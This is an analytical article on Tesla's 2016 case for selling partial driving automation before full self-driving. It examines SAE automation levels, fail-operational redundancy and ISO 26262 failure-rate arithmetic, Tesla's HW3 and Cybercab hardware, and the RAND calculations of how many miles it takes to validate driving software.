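# Partial autonomy before full self-driving: fail-operational hardware, validation miles, regulatory approval and the case for and against

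## Levels of driving automation and the 2016 argument for releasing partial autonomy first

Driving automation is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Most of what carmakers sell under that name is partial automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible for what the car does. Driverless operation, in which no human has to watch or stand ready to take over, exists mainly in taxi fleets that serve parts of certain cities. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, has sold partial automation for more than a decade and has promised its customers driverless operation for about as long.

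In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, a July 2016 post on Tesla's website, chief executive Elon Musk explained why the company was selling partial autonomy before it had full self-driving (Musk, 2016). He argued that the hardware for full self-driving would come first, that proving the software would take much longer, and that regulatory approval would take longer still. In the meantime, he held, partial autonomy was already safer than a person driving alone, and it would be wrong to keep it from people. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "partial" means, and engineers define the word differently from its everyday use.

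### The driving task, the fallback and the six levels

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from SAE International, a standards organisation for the vehicle industry, particularly from its document J3016. The 2021 edition is titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

SAE's basic term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, braking and accelerating. It also includes what SAE calls object and event detection and response, such as watching the road, noticing that a cyclist is about to pull out, and responding. It does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

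The fallback is the response when a part breaks or the car leaves the conditions its maker designed it for. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), defines it as either the user or the system continuing to drive, or one of them bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. (People also use "fallback" for the person or system responsible for this response.) SAE treats driving and the fallback as separate abilities. For example, a system might be able to drive on a motorway for hours but be unable to respond safely if a camera fails.

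The third term, operational design domain, means the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed a feature. One car can have several features with different domains, so Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the terms, assigns the levels to features rather than to vehicles.

With these terms the levels are fairly easy to state.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback |
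| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, within its domain | System | A user who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, within its domain | System | System |
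| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. Combining it with lane centring makes a Level 2 feature. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, gives the example of a traffic jam assistant that does both on a crowded freeway. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job.

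A Level 3 system does the whole driving task, so the human may stop watching but must still respond to a request to take over. SAE revised the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 in 2021 because it had caused confusion. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the revised text allows a Level 3 system to perform some of the fallback itself and a Level 4 system to send some alerts to the people inside. At Level 4, however, safety cannot depend on anyone answering the alert.

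### What a level does and does not measure

SAE assigns levels of driving automation by role rather than skill. A level describes what the designers expect of the human and the system, and it doesn't change when the human fails to meet those expectations. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". SAE's summary sheet, *Automated driving*, describes the levels as technical rather than legal, with no implied order of market introduction. They therefore don't determine who pays after a crash, and they don't imply that a company must sell Level 2 before Level 4.

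Tesla's current Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system even though it changes lanes, takes exits, obeys traffic lights, goes round roundabouts, turns at junctions and steers around obstacles. Tesla defends that classification in *Article 39*, a dossier it assembled to win approval in Europe. It quotes J3016's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature", and argues that even a system able to cope with complex city streets remains Level 2 as long as the design requires a driver to supervise and intervene. This reading of the standard is correct. It also means that the maker largely decides the level of its own product, and that an owner can't tell from "Level 2" whether the car will need help once a mile or once a year.

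Cars of the same model can differ in whether they need a driver. A privately owned Model Y running FSD (Supervised) needs one, while a Model Y in Tesla's taxi service in Texas may have nobody at the wheel. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to the company's unwillingness to give California the data the state requires for anything above Level 2.

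### The argument of July 2016

Musk's "partial autonomy" was Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system of the time. The post appeared on 20 July 2016, when Autopilot was in trouble. News of the first known death of a driver using it was only weeks old, and some critics wanted Tesla to switch the system off. Crowe (2016), in *Tesla Self-Driving Buses, Trucks Part of Musk's Master Plan*, described Autopilot as "engulfed in controversy", and ITPro's *Tesla's master plan targets Uber with autonomous cars* likewise set Musk's safety claim beside the recent death. The passage on autonomy is short, and part of it is plainly a reply to those critics. Its reasoning comes to five premises and a conclusion:

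1. As the technology matures, every Tesla will carry fail-operational hardware, so that the car can still drive itself safely after any one system in it has broken.
2. Refining and validating the software will take much longer than installing the cameras, radar, sonar and computers.
3. Approval will come later still, at different times in different places. Worldwide approval will take something like 6 billion miles of driving.
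4. Partial autonomy, used correctly, is already significantly safer than a person driving alone.
5. It is wrong to hold back a safer product out of fear of bad press or legal liability.

Therefore Tesla should release partial autonomy now.

In SAE's terms, premise 1 describes a car that can be its own fallback, as Level 4 requires, while premise 4 describes a car that relies on the person in the driver's seat as its fallback. Musk was proposing to sell the second kind of car while Tesla worked on the first, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

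Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to expect full autonomy to be late, but the conclusion depends on premises 4 and 5. Someone could accept the first three and still think that Tesla should sell nothing until the driverless version is ready, or reject all three and still want Autopilot on sale because it saves lives today. The first three matter because the safety effect in premise 4 adds up over the length of the wait. Withholding supervised automation for ten years rather than six months would lead to far more deaths if it is safer, and selling it for that long would do correspondingly more harm if it is more dangerous.

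In 2016 Musk estimated that worldwide regulatory approval would require about 6 billion miles of driving. Tesla's cars were then gathering just over 3 million miles of "fleet learning" a day, a pace that would have reached 6 billion in about 2,000 days, in January 2022. The fleet has since grown, and Tesla reports more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) engaged in its European dossier, but regulators have not approved driverless operation worldwide. Musk did not say where the 6 billion figure came from, or whether miles driven with a human supervisor should count towards it.

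To support premise 4, he compared Autopilot with the American average of one road death per 89 million miles. Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance with, as readers knew, one death. This is weak support for "significantly safer", because one death gives very little information about a rate, and the American average includes old cars, motorcycles and every kind of road. He also argued that switching off Autopilot would make no more sense than switching off the autopilot in aircraft. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, had "no criticisms" of the plan as a statement of vision, but told reporters, in remarks that appear in Stanford CIS's *Tesla's Master Plan 2.0*, that in other contexts Tesla needed to share more of the data and analysis behind its conclusions.

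The phrase "when used correctly" narrows Musk's argument. Tesla was releasing Autopilot to every driver who bought it, including those who would look at their phones, so his conclusion depends on an unstated premise that enough people will use the system correctly, or that it is safer even when they don't. Musk was aware of the problem. He explained that Tesla called Autopilot "beta" to reduce complacency, although each release went through extensive internal testing. He said Tesla would remove the label once the system was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle, a much higher standard than Tesla required for selling it.

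The other qualification is in premise 5. Musk called it "morally reprehensible" to delay "simply for fear of bad press or some mercantile calculation of legal liability". This criticism covers only delays with those motives, and few people would defend a company that kept a lifesaving product off the market to avoid embarrassment. It doesn't apply to a company that waits because it can't yet tell whether the product is safer, which is the kind of delay most critics of Autopilot would want to defend.

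The post also implies a second argument. If customers' cars supply the miles that improve and validate the software, then selling partial autonomy early also brings full autonomy closer. Musk calls safety "the most important reason" for early release, which leaves room for others, and his closing summary says that Tesla will reach a tenfold safety gain "via massive fleet learning". This argument could justify some early release even if premise 4 were only roughly true, with supervised driving about as safe as ordinary driving. If supervised driving were clearly less safe, the argument could hardly justify release without asking other road users to bear a risk for later benefits.

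### What Tesla promised its customers, and the position in December 2026

In the 2016 post, Musk told owners what they would get once regulators approved "true self-driving". They could summon the car from almost anywhere and sleep or read on the way. They could also use an app to add it to a shared Tesla fleet, where it would earn money while they were at work or on holiday. Musk gave no date for any of this, and the dates given later have kept moving. In *Tesla Master Plan, Part Deux*, a look back after eight years for CleanTechnica, Zachary Shahan recalled buying a Model 3 in August 2019, amid a push to order the self-driving package before its price rose. He had understood that taxi-level driving was close, but in 2024 the car still needed him at the wheel and had earned him nothing. In July 2025 Musk said that owners would be able to put their cars into the taxi network in 2026 (Mathews,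 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*).

On its third-quarter earnings call on 21 October 2026, Tesla moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 and narrowed the promise. Lambert reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described unsupervised driving in customers' cars as owners adding their vehicles to a fleet that Tesla manages. An owner's car would then drive itself only where Tesla's taxis already operate, and in October most of those zones covered small parts of six metropolitan areas. Owners of older cars with Tesla's third-generation computer, known as HW3, know even less. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) noted that the company passed over a question about upgrades for those cars.

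Six weeks later, at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk went much further, saying he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, describes this as a personal forecast, separate from company guidance and from any regulator's approval. In the Chinese newswire 财联社's record of the meeting, *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), Musk adds that government approval might still delay actual use, and the record gives no firm date for opening the fleet to owners. The forecast is about what the software will be able to do, and under premise 3 of his own argument, permission comes well after that. Given the track record of earlier dates, the October statement is the more useful guide to what a customer might receive in 2027, though it too deserves some doubt.

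FSD (Supervised), which has about 1.7 million paying customers, still requires a driver who watches the road. Tesla's driverless driving takes place in its taxi service, which started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors on board. Smart Cities Dive reported 380,000 unsupervised miles as of the July 2026 earnings call, and the total was nearly 2 million by the October call. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether this included supervised driving, and cited a crowd-sourced count of about 1,300 vehicles. A fleet of that size would have had to average roughly 100 to 150 miles per car per day to go from 2 million to 10 million after the October call. That is plausible for a taxi, so the figure may well include only driverless miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless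 taxi company, had passed 200 million miles by August.

Tesla also plans to sell private buyers the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It was due to reach them by the end of 2026, for about $30,000 plus some $300 a month for the software. At the December meeting, Musk admitted to being "a little bit slow" about it. He said this was because the owner of a stuck Cybercab could not act as the fallback and drive it free, and he thought it would be dangerous to give everyone a way to move one remotely.

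## Fail-operational hardware: what it is and what it can and cannot guarantee

Musk's first premise in 2016 was that "any given system in the car could break" and a Tesla would eventually still drive itself safely. The claim is ambitious because it covers every system, and it leaves open whether driving safely means finishing the journey or only coming to a stop.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

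Engineers have used the terms "fail-safe", "fail-degraded" and "fail-operational" for years without agreeing on what they mean. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that many publications on automated driving did not define them, and proposed definitions based on how much of a function survives a fault. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a state that poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system keeps working below its normal standard, like a petrol car that drives at reduced speed with an engine fault. A fail-operational system keeps working at its full normal standard.

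Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps working long enough to stop the car. A taxi that pulls over after losing a computer meets this looser definition, but the strict one would require it to finish its trip.

Stolte and colleagues illustrate their terms with a steering system in which two electric motors, A and B, push the same rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safety mechanism cuts its force to zero. Motor A is fail-safe because it causes no harm in that state. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B is too weak for that but can still steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded, and the rest of the car may have to adapt, for instance by slowing down. Engineers can therefore build a fail-operational system from fail-safe parts if they include enough of them.

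The example also shows that the label applies to particular faults. The car industry often assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, but Stolte and colleagues point out that a single combination of faults the designers did not cover invalidates a label given to the whole system. The phrase "any given system in the car" applies the one-fault assumption to everything. Taken literally, no car meets that standard, because cars do not have backups for parts such as suspension arms. The phrase makes more sense as a claim about the electrical and electronic systems that do the driving.

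Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that ends a failed trip, counts as safe. A draft of ISO 21448, a standard discussed below, treats this state as safe. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 defines it as the state the car reaches after its stopping manoeuvre, which may still be too risky to call safe. The second view seems better, because a car stopped in the middle lane of a foggy motorway is stable but its passengers are in danger. To reach the hard shoulder, the car needs working steering and some view of the traffic, so how safely it can stop depends on which systems still work after the fault.

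### What takes over when a part fails

Steering, brakes, computers and sensors all run on electricity, so if they share one power supply, its failure could disable them and their backups. A dying battery or a short circuit can lower the voltage across a whole network. The usual remedy is a second network with its own battery, and electronics that monitor the voltage and disconnect the faulty network before it affects the other. Cars with Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's conditional automation for slow motorway traffic, have an additional electrical system with a separate battery, according to the company's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022). Waymo's taxis have independent power sources for each critical driving system. A backup power source can be small if it only has to last until the car stops.

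In most cars, the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the wheels and a booster multiplies the force, so a driver whose booster fails can still stop by pushing harder. Tesla's *Braking and Stopping*, a page of the Cybertruck manual, instructs drivers who see a booster warning to keep the pedal firmly pressed until the vehicle stops, with some help from the hydraulics. Without a driver, a second powered brake has to supply the force, and the electronics have to detect the failure by comparing the braking they commanded with how the wheels respond. Waymo fits a full secondary braking system that can stop the car. Mercedes-Benz duplicates the wheel speed sensors as well, because anti-lock braking depends on them.

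A moving car cannot safely lose its steering. At 100 km/h it covers 28 metres a second, and on a bend it will leave its lane almost at once if nothing turns the wheels. Both companies therefore fit a second steering motor. Waymo gives its second motor independent controllers and separate power supplies. These matter as much as the motor itself, because two motors on one fuse would both stop if the fuse blew.

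Computer failures can be harder to detect. If one of two computers crashes, the other can detect that its messages have stopped. If it keeps running but sends wrong commands, the two will disagree, and the disagreement doesn't show which is at fault. One solution is to add a third computer and take a vote. Another is for each computer to check itself constantly and stop sending commands when a check fails, which engineers call fail-silent behaviour. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes an earlier design that can serve either as two fail-silent channels or as a single fail-operational unit. The wiring must be redundant too. The control system for conditional automation in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) has redundant control units for brakes and steering, connected by separate data networks and fed by redundant power.

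Waymo's website describes a secondary computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the primary one fails. Waymo's post *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) compares the company's computing system to "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit, with either able to take over from the other. Under the strict definitions above, the background computer makes the car fail-safe because it ends the trip with a safe stop. The second arrangement might make the car fail-operational, but Waymo does not specify how far or how fast it would drive after one of the two "engines" failed.

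Sensors fail in two ways. A camera can break, in which case a neighbouring camera with an overlapping view may cover the gap. Low sun, spray or fog can also stop a working camera from seeing clearly, and they probably affect the neighbouring cameras too. Sensors that work on different physical principles help with this second problem. Drive Pilot combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), the system compares their readings so that the car does not brake for a manhole cover or an overpass. The system also locates the car by two unrelated methods, using corrected satellite positioning and comparing signs, poles and guardrails with a stored map.

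Waymo (2026) announced in February that its sixth-generation hardware, which again uses cameras, lidar and radar, would begin driverless operation. Cleaning systems keep the cameras clear, and CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reports the company's explanation that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited. But neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light, so a car that lost all its cameras would have to stop.

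### ISO 26262 and the arithmetic of two channels

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for this work, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how likely it is that the driver or others involved can still avoid harm). Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A, the least demanding, to D.

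A sudden loss of steering at motorway speed would get the highest ratings for severity and exposure. The hazard is at level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could be expected to keep control, level C if at least 90% could, and level B if at least 99% could. The hardware requirements are therefore less strict when the car has a capable, attentive driver, and a carmaker that removes the driver can no longer rely on that reduction.

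The standard also suggests numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out chip. Such failures should lead to the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation at level D, and less than once in 10 million hours at levels B and C. These targets don't cover design mistakes, which the standard tries to prevent through rules for development and testing.

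Adding a second channel could achieve such low failure rates if the two channels fail independently. If each fails once per 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour would then be 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is one-hundredth of the level D target.

Suppose that 2% of failures hit both channels at once. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures, and the cause might be a shared connector, water in the housing or a bad batch of chips. The joint rate is then at least 2% of 1/100,000, or 2 in 10 million hours, which is 2,000 times the rate for independent channels and 20 times the target. To meet the target with the same channels, the designers would have to reduce the shared fraction to 0.1%. Adding a third channel would help little if the same water reached it.

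The first calculation also assumes that the car detects a dead channel and leaves the road within the hour. If a backup can be dead for up to 1,000 hours before a test reveals it, it will be dead about 0.5% of the time, and the joint failure rate rises to about 5 in 100 million hours, even if the two channels have no shared causes of failure.

| Case | Both channels lost, per hour | In a fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day |
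| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures, noticed within the hour | 1 in 10 billion | Once in 27 years |
| ISO 26262 target at level D, for comparison | 1 in 100 million | Once in 100 days |
| Independent, but a dead backup can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours | 5 in 100 million | Once in 20 days |
| 2% of failures hit both channels | 2 in 10 million | Once in 5 days |

The rates in this example are invented, but in general, the reliability of a two-channel system depends mostly on how separate the channels are and how quickly the system detects the first fault. Waymo and Mercedes-Benz list their backups, including second motors and batteries, but don't give failure rates or estimate the fraction of failures shared by both channels. Their documents therefore don't show how often a car would lose both a primary part and its backup.

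### The same mistake on two computers

A computer can also be wrong when all its hardware is working. For example, a neural network might mistake the pale side of a lorry for open sky. A second computer running the same network on the same images will make the same error, so comparing the two will not reveal it. For errors of this kind, the fraction shared by both computers is close to 100%.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these errors as "safety of the intended functionality". It extends to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of their surroundings (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). Developers of these functions must look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, then show by testing, rather than by counting the car's backup parts, that the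 remaining risk is acceptable.

Different software in the second channel should help. For example, Jessica Soares of the chipmaker Nvidia writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the car combines a single trained network for driving with a more conventional program. Waymo has independent collision avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond.

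It's hard to know how independent this makes the channels. Two networks trained on similar recordings may well share blind spots. A simple emergency program can brake for an obstacle but will not detect that the car is on the wrong side of the road. The designer also needs a rule for which channel to follow when they disagree. Braking whenever either channel detects a danger can lead to unintended braking, which can cause a collision from behind. Betschinske and colleagues use this hazard as their worked example for automatic emergency braking.

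### Tesla's computers, and what owners of the older ones were told

Tesla made its fullest public case for redundancy at a 2019 investor event, where it introduced the HW3 computer, which has two identical chips designed by Tesla. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* records Musk's claim that any component, or even the whole computer, could fail and the car could keep driving. He presumably meant one half of the computer, since the car needs at least one working half to drive itself. He also said a robotaxi needs redundancy throughout the vehicle, and that Tesla had designed its hardware for that purpose since October 2016.

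Tesla cars built from October 2016 had an Nvidia computer. Tesla reported a 21-fold improvement in image processing from the hardware that replaced it, which suggests that the Nvidia computer may not have been good enough.

In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that HW3 could not run unsupervised driving software either, because its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can fetch data, is an eighth of that of its successor, HW4. About 4 million cars have HW3, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, and some of their owners had paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for the self-driving package.

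This is a serious problem for the premise, and more backups would not have solved it. A second chip protects against the loss of the first, but it can't make either one powerful enough for software that doesn't exist yet. Musk put the hardware first and the software much later, so nobody could know in 2019 how much computing power the finished software would need. The second chip is also a backup only while one chip can run the whole driving program. If the program grows until it needs both, the system will fail when either chip does.

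Tesla's offers to these owners have been vague. In April Musk suggested setting up small factories to replace the computers and cameras in older cars. In October Tesla passed over the question about free upgrades, which had 557 votes representing 652,900 shares, and Lambert noted that nobody mentioned HW3 during the earnings call. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December an owner asked to be allowed to transfer the package to a new car with HW4 and to get a discount on that car. Musk agreed but gave no amount, date or conditions. 快科技 found no news of the small factories.

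Two days later, Tesla's web page still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March, according to *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026). An owner who transferred would have to buy another car and would still get supervised software, even with version 15, which Tesla began distributing on 21 November.

The newer hardware has a better record. Tesla already runs driverless taxis on ordinary Model Ys, so the hardware can evidently support driverless operation in some places. But those miles provide little evidence about rare double failures. At an average of 20 mph, 10 million miles take 500,000 hours. In that time, two channels with the failure rates in the example above would have about ten single failures and only about a one in ten chance of failing together. Waymo's 200 million miles, or some 10 million hours at the same speed, are more informative,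 because about two double failures would be expected at the 2% rate. Even that is too little to check a target of one in 100 million hours.

Tesla has also chosen to rely on one kind of sensor. The 2016 post listed cameras, radar and sonar, but Tesla has settled on cameras alone since the 2019 event. By that event, Musk was calling lidar "a fool's errand" and predicting that its users would all drop it. He argued that lidar becomes worthless once software can interpret camera images well enough. He may be right about driving skill, but using only cameras makes the car less fault-tolerant, because anything that affects cameras in general can impair its view of the road.

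A camera-only car can respond to fog by slowing down or stopping, as a sensible person would. Drive Pilot won't engage in heavy fog either, even though it has lidar and radar. But the camera-only car has less information to fall back on if it loses its view at speed. Whether that makes it unacceptably dangerous depends on how often this happens, which can't be determined from the design alone.

### The Cybercab

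In an ordinary Tesla, a person can still use the steering wheel and brake pedal if the electronics fail. The Cybercab has neither. It steers by wire and is the first Tesla with brake-by-wire, in which electric actuators at each wheel replace the fluid (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab is the first Tesla with brake-by-wire*). The Drive (2026) noted that it has no master cylinder, the part that turns a push on the pedal into pressure. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* quotes the general rule that electronic components without a mechanical fallback have to be fail-operational.

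Four separate brakes are a promising start, because the loss of one leaves three. But a single fault could still disable all four if they share a power supply or controller. The important questions are whether they do, and what steers the vehicle if a steering motor fails.

Tesla has not answered such questions in public. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified the car, to be answered under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got about four, and replied by the end of October. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Several of the requests concern legal requirements for pedals, mirrors and indicators, so even a public reply might not have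 described the backups. Tesla may have built a thoroughly redundant car, but outsiders cannot yet verify that.

### Why supervised systems can do without it

Partial automation does not need fail-operational hardware. The driver is supervising, so when a component fails the system can switch off and leave the driving to the human. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes this response to failure as fail-silent for this reason. From conditional automation upwards, the human may be looking elsewhere, so the system has to keep operating after a failure until the car reaches a safe state. A carmaker can therefore lawfully sell a fail-safe system as partial automation. How well drivers perform as the backup depends on whether they are paying attention.

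Drive Pilot shows what a car needs to move from supervised to conditional automation. When it detects a fault or the end of its operational design domain, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime, making emergency manoeuvres if necessary. If the driver doesn't respond, it slows to a stop with the hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors. Duplicate steering, braking and power systems keep the car manoeuvrable if one fails, which Mercedes-Benz says makes a safe handover possible. This is a much smaller promise than Musk's, because the backups only have to last until the driver takes over or the car stops, in traffic moving at up to 60 km/h in the original German version.

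Even this modest version has struggled commercially. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 mph in parts of California and Nevada, and InsideEVs put its price at $2,500 a year on top of the special hardware. Mercedes-Benz has turned to a supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which also handles city streets but requires the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The company's stated reasons, according to WardsAuto, were that Drive Pilot was difficult to certify state by state and had limited value to customers. Consumer Reports lists Drive Pilot as not currently offered on the S-Class.

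Nvidia describes the new S-Class as having a "level 4-ready architecture" intended for future robotaxis. Mercedes-Benz has arrived at something like Musk's 2016 plan, with supervised driving on sale now and a car that its supplier considers ready for more autonomy. The two parts of the plan still need separate justifications. Redundant hardware is necessary before anyone can remove the driver, and it would also help in a supervised car by giving an inattentive driver a few more seconds after a fault. But it is no reason to think that supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving. The Autopilot that Musk defended in 2016 ran in cars that, by his own account, did not yet have fail-operational hardware, so that hardware could not have been responsible for any lives Autopilot was saving.

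## How many miles it takes to show that driving software is safe

Musk's second premise was that validating the software would take much longer than installing the hardware, and his third was that worldwide approval would require about 6 billion miles of driving. The obvious way to validate driving software is to let it drive and count what goes wrong. This is slow because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 7,000 years to cover the distance that corresponds to one death.

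In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against that rate. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. The required distance depends on what the tester wants to prove, so Kalra and Paddock calculated it for three claims.

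### Three distances

The simplest test is a run without any failures, where a failure means a death. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile, so the probability of driving that mile without one is R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles in a row without a failure is Rⁿ.

Now suppose that a car is no safer than the average human driver. It could still complete n clean miles by luck, with probability Rⁿ. To reach a confidence level C, the tester has to keep driving until the probability of such luck has fallen to 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the distance:

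n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles and C is 95%, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is roughly three divided by the failure rate, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is about −F when F is small. The 95% means that a car at least as dangerous as the human average would pass the test no more than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe.

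Safe cars often fail this test too. A car twice as safe as the average human driver has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The tester could decide beforehand to allow one death, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Deciding this after a death is not legitimate because extending a test gives a dangerous system another chance to pass by luck, as Betschinske and colleagues explain.

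A tester who expects some deaths may prefer to estimate the death rate. If x people die in n miles, the estimate is x/n. By chance alone, the count would vary between such trials by about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x above and below the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of it. Setting that fraction equal to the desired margin δ gives x = (1.96/δ)². A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A car with half the human death rate would need twice the distance.

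The claim that matters most to the public is probably that the car is better than a human driver. Let H be the human death rate and A the true improvement, so that the car's rate is λ = (1 − A)H. The tester can claim an improvement at 95% confidence when the estimated rate plus a margin of 1.645 standard deviations is still below H. (The multiplier is smaller than 1.96 because only the upper side matters.) If the number of deaths is exactly what one would expect, this happens at

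n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

Showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles. But the number of deaths will be higher than expected about half the time, so a car that really is 20% safer has only an even chance of passing, which statisticians call 50% power. Raising the power to 80% means adding 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same power would take 215 billion miles.

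The distances shrink in proportion as the event becomes more common, so Kalra and Paddock got far smaller figures for injuries and crashes.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failures, so that the rate is at most the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
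| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles exceed every distance in the two right-hand columns but fall short of every distance in the deaths column. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release.

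### Musk's 6 billion miles

Musk did not explain his figure of 6 billion miles or name a regulator that had asked for it. He may have had the RAND report in mind, since it came out earlier the same year and his figure lies between its 5 billion and 11 billion miles, but nothing in his post confirms this.

At human drivers' fatality rate, about 65 people would die over 6 billion miles. By the formulas, that is enough deaths to estimate the rate to within about 24%. If a fleet were truly 20% safer than human drivers, driving that distance would give a 56% chance of showing that it was safer. For an 80% chance, the fleet would have to be about 26% safer.

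Musk's stated goal was a car ten times safer than a human driver, and 6 billion miles is more than enough to show that such a car is safer. It would cause about 7 deaths over that distance instead of 65, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Proving that it was fully ten times safer is harder, because the fleet could have no more than two deaths. Six billion miles is therefore a sensible order of magnitude for showing a large improvement but rather too low for a small one. These calculations assume that the software drove without a human ready to correct it, which was not true of the miles Tesla was collecting.

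Musk repeated his estimate of 6 billion miles years later, when Tesla was testing FSD on customers, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*. In January 2026 he raised the threshold for "safe unsupervised" driving to 10 billion miles, which the supervised fleet has since passed, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). With 10 billion unsupervised miles, the chance of detecting a 20% improvement would be about 75%.

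### What the formulas assume

RAND's formulas assume that the car's software never changes, that it is driven on roads representative of those where people will use it, that the human death rate is known exactly, and that every death is an independent event. None of these assumptions is quite true, and engineers who specialise in system safety have criticised calculations of this kind for years. Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper "dated" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for such engineers, and listed reasons why a good result might not mean that a car is acceptably safe. The first was that each software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the miles driven before it.

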